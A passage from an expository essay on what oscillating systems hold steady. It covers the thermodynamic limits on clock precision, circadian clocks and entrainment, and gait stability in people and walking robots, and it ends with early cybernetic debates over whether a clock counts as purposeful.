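Inertia provides another exception, because the bound applies to systems in which friction stops any motion almost at once. In Pietzonka's model, a pendulum that swings only because of thermal jostling lets a counter take a step each time it passes the bottom. The pendulum's own motion releases no net heat, and the clock can beat the bound even when friction is strong enough to leave only about one recognisable oscillation. Izumida calculated how far below the bound a clock with an escapement can go. For weak friction and weak pushes, the quantity that Barato and Seifert showed to be at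 least 2, in units of kT, is about s²/2, where s is the strength of the friction and pushes relative to the pendulum's free motion. For s = 0.05 this is 0.00125, or 1,600 times below the bound. Izumida's simulations of three clock models agreed with the formula when s was small and the swing was wide compared with its thermal fluctuations. There is still a trade-off, because for a given s, halving the rate at which the phase wanders doubles the heat released.

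Oscillators without inertia, which include many chemical clocks, cannot avoid this limit in the same way. Santolin and Falasco (2025), in *Dissipation bounds the coherence of stochastic limit cycles*, found that the entropy produced per cycle limits how many cycles pass before noise scrambles the timing. *Duality between dissipation-coherence trade-off and thermodynamic speed limit* (2025) extends the proof to general limit cycles with weak noise.

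Quantum mechanics offers another way round the bound. In *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics* (2025), Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues propose a ring of linked quantum systems with a single packet of energy travelling round it. The packet moves without loss except at one link, where it makes an irreversible jump that counts as a tick. A longer ring makes the time between ticks more regular without adding lossy links. The entropy per tick needs to grow only as the logarithm of the ring's length, just enough to suppress backward jumps, so accuracy rises exponentially with entropy. The design is theoretical and depends on carefully tuned links, although it can tolerate small errors in them.

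An experiment has since shown that a quantum device can beat the classical bound by a modest margin. Sundelin, Nordqvist and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum thermal machine surpassing the classical thermodynamic limit on precision*, built a superconducting circuit that emits a steady stream of microwave photons, and compared the stream's irregularity with the entropy produced. The quantity that cannot fall below 2 in the classical case was 1.71 ± 0.17 at 81 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. At 31 thousandths of a degree, this quantity stayed above 2 because the same heat produces more entropy when it flows into colder surroundings.

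## What do circadian clocks hold steady?

Circadian clocks produce daily rhythms in living things, such as those of sleep, hormones and body temperature. Like a pendulum clock, a circadian clock runs on a limit cycle, but daylight also corrects it. It keeps going for some time in constant darkness.

Three quantities describe a circadian clock's behaviour. The period is the time one cycle takes without outside cues. The amplitude is the strength of the rhythm. The phase relative to dawn is how long before or after sunrise a daily event such as waking occurs. Biologists have disturbed all three and found that organisms keep the period steady by themselves, keep the amplitude only loosely steady, and keep the phase steady only if they get light or some other daily cue.

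### How cells keep time

In animal cells, the rhythm comes from genes that switch themselves off after a delay. A cell makes proteins from its clock genes, including one called PER. Over several hours, PER builds up, enters the nucleus and blocks the genes that produced it. The cell then breaks down the PER, the genes become active again, and the cycle restarts.

The delay is essential, because feedback that acted at once would simply bring the protein to a steady level. A minimal model shows this. Let x be the amount by which the protein exceeds its balance level, and suppose that production responds to the level τ hours earlier:

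dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

Deviations die away if kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow into an oscillation if it is greater. At the threshold the period is 4τ, so a delay of six hours gives a 24-hour cycle. In a real cell, production has a maximum and cannot fall below zero, so the oscillation stops growing and settles into a limit cycle.

Circadian rhythms can arise without gene feedback, although biologists had found such feedback in so many organisms that they came to see it as the general source of these rhythms. *Monomer-Shuffling and Allosteric Transition in KaiC Circadian Oscillation* describes the experiment that showed this. In 2005 Nakajima and colleagues mixed three proteins from a cyanobacterium, a single-celled organism that lives by photosynthesis, with the cellular fuel ATP. The test tube contained no DNA or RNA and the amount of protein stayed constant, yet the proteins went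 through a daily cycle.

The three proteins are KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. KaiC forms rings of six units and can attach phosphate groups to itself or remove them. During the day phase, KaiA binds to KaiC and speeds up the attachment. Once KaiC carries enough phosphate, KaiB binds to it and captures the KaiA as well. Without free KaiA, KaiC loses its phosphate and releases the other two proteins, and the cycle begins again. All the rings draw on the same supply of KaiA, so a few rings in the night phase can hold back the rest, which helps keep them in step. *Elucidating the Ticking of an In Vitro Circadian Clockwork* (Mori, Williams and colleagues, 2007) presents a model in which the rings also stay in step by swapping units.

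The first mixtures ran for at least three cycles, according to *A Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock Based on the Kai Oscillator*, and mutant forms of KaiC had the same periods in the test tube as in living cells. *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators* reports that at least 30% of the genes in the living cell need the three proteins for their daily rhythm.

### The period

For decades researchers overestimated the period of the human clock, putting it at about 25 hours, because people who lived in isolation and chose their own bedtimes drifted later by about an hour a day. These people also controlled their lamps, and they tended to have them on late in their biological evening, when light delays the clock.

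In 1999 a team in Boston published an experiment that avoided this problem with a method called forced desynchrony. The team kept 24 healthy people, 11 young men and 13 people aged 64 to 74, in rooms with no sign of the time for 29 to 38 days. For about three and a half weeks, they lived 28-hour days, going to bed four hours later each day, with light of only about 15 lux while they were awake. The human clock cannot follow a 28-hour day, so their rhythms of body temperature, melatonin and cortisol ran at their own pace, independent of the sleep schedule.

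The average period was 24.18 hours in both age groups, and nearly 90% of the estimates lay between 24.00 and 24.35 hours. One man's period was 24.28 hours on the 28-hour schedule and 24.29 hours on a 20-hour schedule, but 25.07 hours when he controlled his own lights.

Temperature is a harder test for a chemical clock. Most biochemical reactions go two to three times faster when the temperature rises by 10 °C, so an unprotected 24-hour clock would speed up to a cycle of 8 to 12 hours. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh tested this with fruit flies, which emerge from their pupae at a particular time of day. In constant darkness, their emergence rhythm kept its 24-hour period from 16 to 26 °C, as *Time-Series RNA Sequencing Reveals Temperature-Specific and Temperature-Compensated Circadian Genes in Drosophila* recounts. This stability is called temperature compensation.

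Mammals regulate their body temperature, which makes the same experiment difficult. Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, avoided this problem by activating a group of brain cells that put mice into a state like hibernation. The animals' bodies and brains cooled to about 25 °C, and the mice became active again 1,000 to 3,000 minutes after the injection that triggered this state. A reaction whose speed doubles with every 10 °C would slow 2.3-fold when cooled by 12 °C. If the clock had slowed that much, it would have fallen more than nine hours behind in even 1,000 minutes. In the 16 mice that cooled enough, the activity rhythm ended up between about one hour early and two hours late. The shifts varied more than in the uncooled mice, so the compensation was good but not perfect.

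In the cooled suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain region that acts as the main clock in mammals, electrodes recorded a much weaker daily rhythm of firing with an unchanged period. The rhythm of cyanobacteria also weakens in the cold while its period stays about the same, and below a certain temperature the rhythm stops. Hirano and colleagues note that researchers regard this loss of amplitude as one way in which compensation works. If the reactions run at half speed but the protein levels only have to change half as much, the cycle takes the same time.

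A constant period is not always best, however. The clocks of some wild strains of thale cress and barley run faster in the heat, and *Early birds and night owls*, a 2026 review, reports that these shorter periods are associated with better growth at high temperatures.

### The amplitude

If the clock runs on a limit cycle, a push of the right strength and timing should send it to the centre of the loop, where it has no phase. Winfree looked for this state in fruit flies. He moved pupae from constant light into darkness, which started their clocks together, and about seven hours later gave them a dim blue light for a little under a minute. The flies then emerged at all hours. Other timings or durations of the light only shifted the rhythm. The population would look much the same whether every clock had stopped or the clocks were running out of step, so the result doesn't distinguish the two.

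*Bright light induction of strong (type 0) resetting* (1989) reports 45 trials in which people were exposed to five hours of bright light in each of three successive cycles. The light caused strong resetting, in which the new phase depends little on the old one. Two years later, Jewett, Kronauer and Czeisler reported that fewer cycles of bright light, given when the clock is most sensitive, greatly reduced the amplitude of the rhythm and in some cases apparently abolished the rhythm altogether. A patent, *Assessment and modification of circadian phase and amplitude*, turns this into a procedure that takes less than about 36 hours. It combines 8 to 12 hours of darkness around the time when body temperature peaks with bright light around the time when body temperature is lowest.

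A weak rhythm is also easier to shift. Suppose a push moves the clock sideways by half the normal radius of its loop, and the isochrons are straight rays. At full amplitude, this changes the phase by 27 degrees, or 1.8 hours. At a quarter of that amplitude, it changes the phase by 63 degrees, or 4.2 hours. In the model of *Time optimal entrainment control for circadian rhythm*, the fastest way to reset the clock with light of up to 10,000 lux nearly extinguishes the rhythm on the way, while with a limit of 100 lux the clock stays close to its limit cycle. Dijk, Duffy and colleagues (2012), in *Amplitude Reduction and Phase Shifts of Melatonin, Cortisol and Other Circadian Rhythms*, found a milder loss of amplitude in 14 men whose sleep and light they moved ten hours earlier over five days.

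The amplitude of the human circadian clock is hard to measure. In some recent models, it represents how synchronized the firing of cells in the suprachiasmatic nucleus is, which nobody can observe directly in a living person. Researchers instead estimate it from melatonin or body temperature, which can disagree. Walch, Tavella and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond phase shifting*, point out that women have higher melatonin peaks than men but a smaller temperature rhythm.

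### How daylight sets the phase

With a period of 24.18 hours, the human clock would fall about 11 minutes further behind the sun each day, and after a month it would be more than five hours late. Light prevents this because it moves the clock forward in the early morning and back in the evening. If the clock is late, more of the morning light falls in the part of its cycle where light moves it forward, which corrects the delay.

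A simple equation captures this process, which is called entrainment. Let ψ be the clock's phase minus the phase of the light cycle, chosen so that ψ is zero when a clock with a perfectly matched period has settled. Then

dψ/dt = Δω − K sin ψ,

where Δω is the frequency mismatch, the rate at which the clock would gain on the sun without any correction, and K is the strength of the light's effect. In darkness K is zero and ψ drifts forever. In daylight ψ stops changing when

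sin ψ = Δω/K.

This equation has a solution only if the mismatch is no larger than K. If the mismatch is smaller than K, there are two solutions, one of them stable. An isolated clock has only a cycle with no preferred phase, but the phase difference between an entrained clock and the sun returns to a fixed point.

For the human clock, Δω is −11 minutes per day. If K is 60 minutes per day, the clock settles about 41 minutes later than a perfectly matched clock would. If K is 20, it settles about 2.2 hours later. With K at 60, a small timing error shrinks to 0.77 of its size each day and halves in less than three days. In limit-cycle terms, light has reduced the multiplier along the loop from 1 to 0.77. The sine curve only roughly approximates the real response to light, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict anyone's wake-up time.

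An early test of entrainment involved two young men who lived in isolated apartments. *Precision Light for the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes how their rhythms ran at about 25 hours for 25 days while they controlled their own lamps. The researchers then imposed a 24-hour cycle of light and darkness for nine days, which the men followed after a few days of adjustment. When they regained control of the lamps, their rhythms drifted again from the phase the light had set. This suggests that the light had shifted the clock itself. If it had only forced them to sleep and wake at certain times, their rhythms should have returned to the phase they would have reached without the nine days.

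Light can correct only a limited mismatch. A day on Mars lasts 24.65 hours, which would require a delay of about 28 minutes a day. Scheer, Wright and colleagues (2007) state in *Plasticity of the Intrinsic Period of the Human Circadian Timing System* that the human clock cannot delay this much in the light that astronauts usually get. In the model, K must therefore be below 28 minutes per day in such light. The 28-hour day of the Boston experiment is far outside the range that light can correct, with a mismatch of 3.8 hours per cycle. The phase difference keeps cycling, so light falls on every part of the clock's cycle, and the advances and delays it causes almost cancel. With K at 20 minutes per cycle, the remaining error is less than a minute a day.

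That cancellation depends on light neither speeding up nor slowing down the clock on average. Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon (2024), in *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period*, question the standard method because blind people whose clocks run freely have an average period of 24.50 hours, compared with 24.15 hours for sighted people under forced desynchrony. If light speeds up the clock on average, the method underestimates the period, and the true daily correction could be nearer half an hour. But the figure for blind people may be too high, because those with periods close to 24 hours can stay synchronized to the day through weaker cues such as regular mealtimes, which excludes them from the average.

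### Do matched clocks help organisms to reproduce?

To find out whether a circadian rhythm is useful to a cell or just a by-product of its chemistry, Carl Johnson's laboratory at Vanderbilt University grew cyanobacteria with different periods in competition. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* (Jabbur, Dani and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments. The normal strain had a period of about 25 hours, and mutations in the *kai* genes gave other strains periods of about 22 and 30 hours. The researchers mixed two strains in roughly equal numbers, diluted the culture at intervals so that it could keep growing, and tracked the share of each.

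| Light and darkness | Strain that took over |
|---|---|
| 11 hours of each | 22-hour mutant |
| 12 hours of each | normal strain (25 hours) |
| 15 hours of each | 30-hour mutant |
| constant light | none |

Over many cycles, all three light-dark schedules supply the same total amount of light, so the outcome depended on timing. The mutations cannot have been simply harmful, since each mutant beat the normal strain on the schedule that suited it. The strains multiplied at about the same rate when grown separately, and differed only in competition. A strain without a rhythm lost quickly to the normal strain under 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, but slightly outcompeted it in constant light.

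On a common account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection has preserved it. These experiments are good evidence that circadian rhythms have a function in this sense, at least in cyanobacteria. Jabbur and colleagues argue that selection acts on the phase relative to dawn, and the period matters because it helps to determine that phase, as it does in the equation for ψ. Evidence from hamsters supports this reading. Hamsters with a 22-hour period followed a 24-hour day at the wrong phase and developed severe health problems, which disappeared on a 22-hour day. Those with a 20-hour period could not follow the 24-hour day at all but stayed healthy.

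Results in other species are less uniform. In mixed plantings, thale cress mutants died less often when their clock's period was close to that of the light cycle. Among mice in outdoor enclosures, the frequency of a gene variant that shortens the clock's period fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in 14 months, although the variant may also affect other processes. Fruit flies with long periods did better on long days, but those with short periods did no better on short days.

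Selection can remove a circadian rhythm when there is no daily cycle. Mendaña, Santos-Merino and colleagues (2025), in *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria*, grew cyanobacteria for about 1,200 generations in constant bright light, with high temperature and plenty of carbon dioxide. The evolved strain grew about six times as fast as its ancestor in those conditions, and the clock gene the researchers tracked no longer had a daily rhythm. One of the mutations responsible shortened SasA, a protein that relays the state of the Kai proteins to the cell's genes. The ancestor grew faster at ordinary levels of carbon dioxide. Flies may be different, since Jabbur and colleagues describe populations that still had working clocks after more than 600 generations in constant light.

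### Clocks that need a daily push

Some clocks are damped, so in constant conditions each cycle is weaker than the last until the system comes to rest at a fixed point, which is its attractor. A daily push from the light keeps the rhythm going. If the rhythm decays at rate γ and its natural frequency differs from the light's by δ, its phase settles arctan(δ/γ) away from that of a clock whose frequency matches the light's. The clock can follow the light at any mismatch, but its rhythm weakens as the mismatch grows. Such a clock converges to a cycle only if the light is counted as part of the system.

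Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the ancient cyanobacterial proto-circadian clock system KaiABC*, provide evidence that the Kai clock may have begun this way. They compared the Kai proteins of modern species to infer the versions that existed about 950 million years ago, when a day lasted about 18 hours. The ancient proteins did not oscillate in a test tube, and cells that carried them had no rhythm in constant light. But when nine hours of light alternated with nine of darkness, gene activity in these cells rose and fell with the light, unlike in cells without any *kai* genes.

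Li and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of cells carrying the ancient and the modern proteins and grew them for 14 days. The ancient version won on the 18-hour day, and the modern version won on the 24-hour day. Grown separately, the ancient cells had only a small advantage on the 18-hour day, and it appeared late in the experiment. The modern cells grew better on 15-hour and 21-hour days. Li and colleagues suggest that the ancient proteins worked like an hourglass, which measures a stretch of time but needs something to turn it over.

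Some living cyanobacteria may have clocks of this kind. The common marine cyanobacterium *Prochlorococcus* has no gene for KaiA, and Li and colleagues infer from this that it has no self-sustaining clock. A 2026 review, *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, disputes that KaiA is essential, and suggests that the rhythm in *Prochlorococcus* may come from a slow cycle in KaiC itself, from unidentified proteins or from the cell's metabolism.

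## What does a stable gait hold steady?

A walking person makes much the same movements with every stride and usually settles back into them after a small stumble. Nerve circuits in the spinal cord supply part of this cycle by generating a regular rhythm, and the mechanics of the legs supply another part. On a gentle slope, the mechanics alone can sustain the cycle.

### Rhythm in the spinal cord

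A central pattern generator is a neural circuit that produces a rhythmic output without rhythmic input. Physiologists long disagreed about whether such circuits drive walking, or whether the sensation of each movement triggers the next. In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown cut the spinal cords of cats, disconnecting the hind legs from the brain, and cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the legs. The muscles that bend and straighten the ankle still contracted alternately.

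The dispute went on for decades. *Blue plaque review series*, a 2026 review of Graham Brown's work, describes a 1960 experiment in which Hughes and Wiersma recorded the rhythm that drives the swimming limbs of crayfish. The rhythm looked normal while one nerve root still linked the limbs to the nerve cord, and changed when they cut that root. They took this as support for the sensory theory, but the review presents their recordings as clear evidence of a central rhythm.

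Experiments on decerebrate cats, which have a severed brainstem, showed that walking needs little input from the rest of the brain. In 1966 the Soviet researchers Shik, Severin and Orlovsky sent a steady train of electrical pulses into the midbrain of such cats, and the cats walked on a treadmill. Stronger pulses made them trot and then gallop. The pulses did not follow the rhythm of the steps, so the step timing had to come from elsewhere.

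*Brainstem neural mechanisms controlling locomotion with special reference to basal vertebrates* credits Sten Grillner's group with discovering central pattern generators in the spinal cord in the 1970s. The clearest demonstration uses the lamprey, a jawless, eel-like fish. Researchers remove its spinal cord, strip away the muscle and bathe the cord in a drug that excites nerve cells. *A synaptic mechanism for network synchrony* explains that the left and right sides of the cord then fire in alternating bursts, as they do during swimming. The drug supplies no rhythm, and inhibition between the two sides keeps them alternating.

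Researchers still disagree about whether each side of the spinal cord can produce a rhythm alone. Messina and colleagues reported that half a lamprey cord could not. Cangiano and Grillner (2018), in *Elimination of Left-Right Reciprocal Coupling in the Adult Lamprey Spinal Cord*, reply that each half did so in their experiments, and that the connections between the halves slow the rhythm and make the two sides alternate.

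Sensory feedback fits the rhythm to the body and the ground. *Flexor and Extensor Ankle Afferents Broadly Innervate Locomotor Spinal Shox2 Neurons* notes that cats with cut spinal cords adjust their step rate to the speed of a treadmill. To speed up, mammals mostly shorten the stance phase, when the foot is on the ground, according to *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion and role of supraspinal drives*. Feedback can also set the phase of the gait, as daylight does for a body clock. When a device pushed rhythmically at the ankles of 19 walkers, 18 of them synchronized their steps with it, but only if its rhythm was close to their usual cadence.

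### Machines that walk downhill

A spinal cord in a dish keeps a rhythm without a body to hold up, whereas passive walkers have legs but no nerves, motor or controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) showed that some two-legged machines, once started on a shallow slope, settle into a steady gait much like a human one. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) described a two-legged toy that falls over from every standing position yet walks stably, so its stability comes from the motion.

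The simplest device of this kind is the rimless wheel, a hub with stiff spokes and no rim. It pivots downhill over one spoke until the next one hits the ground. Let ω be its turning speed just after a spoke lands, in units that make the spoke length and gravity both 1. The spokes are an angle 2α apart and the ground slopes at an angle γ. Each step lowers the hub by 2 sin α sin γ, which adds twice that amount to ω². The landing then leaves only a fraction cos 2α of the speed, so

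(ω_next)² = cos²(2α) × (ω² + 4 sin α sin γ).

Andronov's clock follows the same kind of rule: in each cycle it gains a fixed amount of energy and loses a fixed proportion of its energy. If the wheel's spokes are 0.3 radians (17 degrees) apart and the slope is 0.004 radians (0.23 degrees), the steady value of ω is 0.158. With spokes one metre long, the hub moves at about half a metre per second just after each landing. A small error in speed shrinks to 0.913 of its size at each step, so it halves in about eight steps.

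The wheel also needs a minimum speed to pass over the top of each spoke. Here that takes an ω of 0.146, so a knock that removes more than 8% of the wheel's speed just after a landing will stop it. The wheel tolerates speeds of up to about six times the steady value, above which the spoke leaves the ground.

### The simplest walking model

A walker, unlike a wheel, has to bring its next leg forward in time. In 1998 Garcia, Chatterjee, Ruina and Coleman published a model with two straight legs, a hinge and a mass at the hip, and feet of almost no mass. The free leg swings forward like a pendulum while the hip passes over the other leg. Without a knee to lift it, the free foot briefly dips below the floor, which the model ignores. The state just after each landing depends on only two numbers, the angle and the speed of the leg now on the ground, so the return map acts on a plane. The only adjustable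 parameter is the slope of the floor.

On slopes of up to about 0.015 radians (0.86 degrees), the model has a stable cycle in which every step is the same. On slightly steeper slopes it limps, alternating between two different steps. As the slope increases further, the pattern repeats only after four steps, then eight, and so on. This series of period doublings ends in chaos. Above about 0.019 radians (1.09 degrees), the model falls no matter how it starts.

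In the chaotic gait, no step exactly repeats an earlier one, and two walkers that start almost identically soon take quite different steps. Each step still ends in a state from which the walker can take another, so irregular steps alone do not mean that a walker is about to fall.

A perfectly regular gait can be fragile. Schwab and Wisse mapped the walking model's basin of attraction in 2001, and *How to Keep From Falling Forward* (Wisse, Schwab and colleagues, 2005) explains the result. To map the basin, they divided the plane of starting states into small cells and followed each cell through the return map until the model fell or settled into a repeating gait. On a slope of 0.004 radians, the basin was a thin sliver with only 0.3% of the area of the largest basin that any control of the swinging leg could produce. Small errors die out at this slope because the multipliers are all below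 1, but the multipliers don't measure how large an error the walker can survive.

On steeper slopes the basin shrinks further. Above about 0.0075 radians its edge also becomes fractal, so in places a tiny difference in the starting state determines whether the model walks or falls. The gait is still a simple repeating step at this slope, which is well below the slope where chaos begins.

Wisse and colleagues found a simple rule for preventing forward falls, which is to swing the free leg forward quickly and hold it there, not too far ahead. In their model, a spring at the hip pulls the free leg towards a fixed angle and switches sides at each landing. A stiffer spring gave a larger basin, and an infinitely stiff one would turn the walker into a rimless wheel. The controller has to detect only the landing. However, no movement of the free leg can prevent a backward fall, which happens when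 the hip is too slow to pass over the leg on the ground. The group also demonstrated the rule on Mike, a robot with air-powered muscles at its hip.

### Position never repeats

The states described so far include the angles and speeds of the legs but not the walker's location. A full description would include location, which never returns to an earlier value on a straight walk. The trajectory of a steady gait in the full state space is therefore more like a corkscrew than a closed loop, with posture and speeds repeating while position advances by one stride per turn. The gait is a limit cycle only in a state space that leaves out position.

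On an even slope, nothing returns a walker to a particular place, so an error in position persists, as an error in phase does. If a shove just after a landing raises the rimless wheel's speed ω from 0.158 to 0.2, the extra speed fades over a few dozen steps. By then, the wheel is about seven steps (two metres with one-metre spokes) ahead of an identical wheel that nobody pushed, and it keeps that lead.

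Dingwell, Robb and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of an attention demanding task on dynamic stability during treadmill walking*, tracked a marker at the base of the neck in 13 young adults as they walked on a treadmill. The participants wandered about on the belt, so the researchers analysed the marker's velocity instead of its position.

### Measuring human gait

Nobody knows the equations of human walking, so researchers estimate its stability from the small variations between strides. *Assessing the stability of human locomotion* (Bruijn, Meijer and colleagues, 2013) reviews the methods. One method estimates Floquet multipliers, the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink over one cycle. Researchers treat the average stride as the cycle and work out how the deviation in one stride predicts the deviation in the next.

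*Conservation of Reactive Stabilization Strategies in the Presence of Step Length Asymmetries* reports such estimates for 17 people whose walking the experimenters disturbed. The largest multiplier averaged between 0.57 and 0.63, depending on how unequal the left and right steps were. At 0.6, about 8% of a deviation remains after five strides (ten steps), compared with 40% for the rimless wheel, so people recover much faster. However, Bruijn and colleagues point out that using the average stride as the cycle leads to an underestimate, so the human multipliers may be too low.

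The other common measure, the local divergence exponent, is based on the Lyapunov exponent. Researchers find two moments in a recording when the body was in nearly the same state, and measure how fast the two stretches of walking separate afterwards. The short-term exponent covers the first step or stride, and the long-term exponent usually covers the fourth to the tenth stride. Svoboda, Bizovska and Janura (2026), in *Functional differences between lower limbs during gait in relation to fall risk*, used shin sensors on 131 older people and found averages of about 0.8 to 1.3 for the short-term exponent and 0.01 to 0.03 for the long-term one.

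Noise is a simpler explanation than chaos for the positive short-term values. The muscles and the ground introduce small errors at every moment, so two nearly identical strides soon differ as much as any two strides usually do. Each error can still fade from one stride to the next, as the multipliers indicate. When Su and Dingwell added more noise to a simple passive walking model, the short-term exponent rose although the model's basin stayed the same. Dingwell and colleagues point out that in a chaotic system without noise, the logarithm of the separation would grow linearly. In their recordings it did not, so they saw no basis for defining a true Lyapunov exponent for human walking.

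A more uniform gait isn't necessarily more stable, either. In half of Dingwell and colleagues' trials, participants walked while naming the printed colour of words that spelled out a different colour. Their trunk movements varied less than in ordinary walking, but some measures of stability improved slightly and others got slightly worse.

### Do the measurements predict falls?

The largest Floquet multiplier is a poor predictor of falls. Bruijn and colleagues report that in several walking models it was unrelated to the chance of falling. It describes the deviation that fades most slowly, which is not necessarily the one that leads to a fall. There was little evidence from people when they wrote, and it included a comparison of four older people with a history of falls and four without.

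The short-term exponent predicts falls better. *Daily-Life Gait Quality as Predictor of Falls in Older People* (van Schooten, Pijnappels and colleagues, 2016) followed 319 people with an average age of 75, who wore a sensor on the lower back for a week and then reported their falls for up to a year. People whose front-to-back movements diverged faster fell sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate of divergence went with a 29% higher rate of first falls and a 61% higher rate of second falls. Models that also included fall history, alcohol consumption and muscle strength had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.72 for first falls and 0.69 to 0.76 for second falls. The AUC is roughly the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a person who falls than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

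A smaller study suggests that the exponent may add little to an ordinary examination. Bizovska, Svoboda and colleagues (2018), in *Local dynamic stability during gait for predicting falls in elderly people*, followed 131 people for a year, 15 of whom fell more than once. In distinguishing these 15 from the people who never fell, the exponent of the trunk's sideways movement had an AUC of 0.673, compared with 0.757 for a standard clinical test of balance and gait and 0.755 for the two combined. Van Schooten and colleagues found no link between falls and sideways divergence, but Bizovska and colleagues found their strongest hint of a difference in that direction. The 2026 study with shin sensors, apparently of the same 131 people, found no difference in either exponent between the 50 who fell and the 81 who did not.

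The behaviour of the simplest walking model makes this modest record unsurprising. Both measures describe recovery from small errors, but a fall usually follows a large one, such as a trip. Bruijn and colleagues say that stable walking requires recovering from small disturbances, recovering from large ones that call for a change in behaviour, and being able to withstand larger disturbances than the person meets. A person could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. Someone with weak muscles, unable to recover from a large error, might correct every small one carefully and so look very stable in an undisturbed test.

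### The cycle, the journey or staying upright

Under Flint's definition, a walker's target could be its limit cycle, forward travel or not falling. The limit cycle fits best for a passive walker, which settles into it and returns to it after a small push. On the steeper slopes where the gait is chaotic, a strange attractor takes the place of the limit cycle.

A walker's owner cares that it doesn't fall, but not falling makes a poor target for this definition. The states from which the simplest walking model never falls are, apart from a negligible set, the same as its basin of attraction, so this target fails for the same reason as the capped bottle of water. Forward travel doesn't work either, because the distance covered grows without limit and the walker never settles in any set of positions. Nor does a destination, since a passive walker would go straight past it.

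People respond to a large disturbance differently from passive walkers. Bruijn and van Dieën (2018) explain in *Control of human gait stability through foot placement* that the body's centre of mass is outside the area supported by the feet for most of the walking cycle, so where the next foot lands is crucial. Someone who trips may take a long, quick or sideways step, unlike their usual stride, to stay upright and then resume their normal gait. This suggests that a person's priority is to stay upright and that the cycle is their normal way of doing so. A passive walker can stay upright only through its cycle, so observing one cannot show whether staying upright or keeping the cycle has priority.

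### Robots that walk in cycles

Engineers who build walking robots have to choose what the controller should hold steady. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, an MIT course text, treats walking as a problem of stabilizing a cycle instead of a fixed point. Hybrid zero dynamics, a method that Westervelt, Grizzle and Koditschek developed in the early 2000s, applies this idea to robots with motors in their joints but none where the foot meets the ground.

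The controller makes each joint follow a chosen function of the robot's progress through the step, measured for example by the angle of the leg on the ground. It does not use a clock, so a robot that is pushed back continues from where it is instead of rushing to catch up. If the joints follow their functions exactly, only the forward motion over the supporting foot remains free. The engineers choose the functions so that the joints still match them after each landing. They can then check stability with a return map for a single number related to the squared speed. The next value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a constant, as for the rimless wheel.

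Another approach gives the robot an artificial pattern generator. Aguirre-Ollinger controls a simple walking model with oscillators that adapt their frequency to the movement of the legs, and uses a return map to find the resulting cycles. The model predicts that stride frequency rises in proportion to the strength of the push at the hip. Like the spinal cord, this controller combines an internal rhythm with feedback from the body.

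By 2025 many humanoid robots used learned controllers instead. Designers train a neural network in simulation, typically rewarding it for moving at a commanded velocity and penalising it for falling or wasting effort. Some also give the network a clock signal or reward it for alternating its feet regularly, and others train it to imitate recorded human movement. If they do none of these, any cycle that appears is a by-product of moving at the right speed without falling.

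Training usually includes random shoves and changes in the ground, which helps the robot recover from disturbances far larger than a passive walker could withstand. But designers lose the simple stability test of hybrid zero dynamics and have to estimate the robot's limits from trials, as researchers do with people. Some learned controllers can also get a humanoid back on its feet after a fall, so the states from which it can return to walking include lying on the ground.

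## Do existing definitions of optimization count a clock?

Some definitions count a clock as an optimizer and others don't. They differ over whether a target can be a motion instead of an end state, and whether returning to something after a disturbance is enough to make it a goal. Clocks have been an example in this debate since 1943.

### No final condition

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose in a way that would apply equally to animals and machines. They ignored the inside of an object and looked only at how it and its surroundings affect each other. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

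By this standard, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose of its own. A roulette wheel has none, and neither does a gun, which can also fire at random. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's behaviour is merely orderly, because there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives".

The three also held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. If the feedback is poorly damped, a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, turns back too far and swings ever more widely until it misses. They compared this to the way a patient with damage to the cerebellum brings a glass to the mouth, with a hand that shakes more and more. They discussed oscillation only as a way of missing a goal.

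Yet their definition may include some clocks, since it allows a correlation in time. A body clock exposed to daylight settles at a constant lag behind sunrise, and the size of its error determines how far the light shifts it. This constant lag looks like a final condition reached by negative feedback. A pendulum clock on a wall has no such relation to anything outside it.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost everything in the paper. He pointed out that its definition of behaviour applies even to a motionless object if things around it move. The paper also left "correlation" undefined. Taylor took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation, and mentioned a stricter sense that requires a constant relation, like the one between the two hands of a clock. On either reading, nearly everything seems to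 reach a correlation with something. Taylor also imagined a ship towing a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope would correct the torpedo's course whenever it strayed, and the torpedo might eventually hit the ship, so by the paper's account it too would seem to have a purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, dismissed some of these complaints as verbal and kept their behavioural test. They gave the example of a car that follows a man in order to run him down (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices), and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a human driver. Taylor answered that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and proposed an account of purpose based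 on desires and beliefs, which need not be conscious. That account excludes clocks, but it also excludes homing torpedoes.

### Flint's satellite

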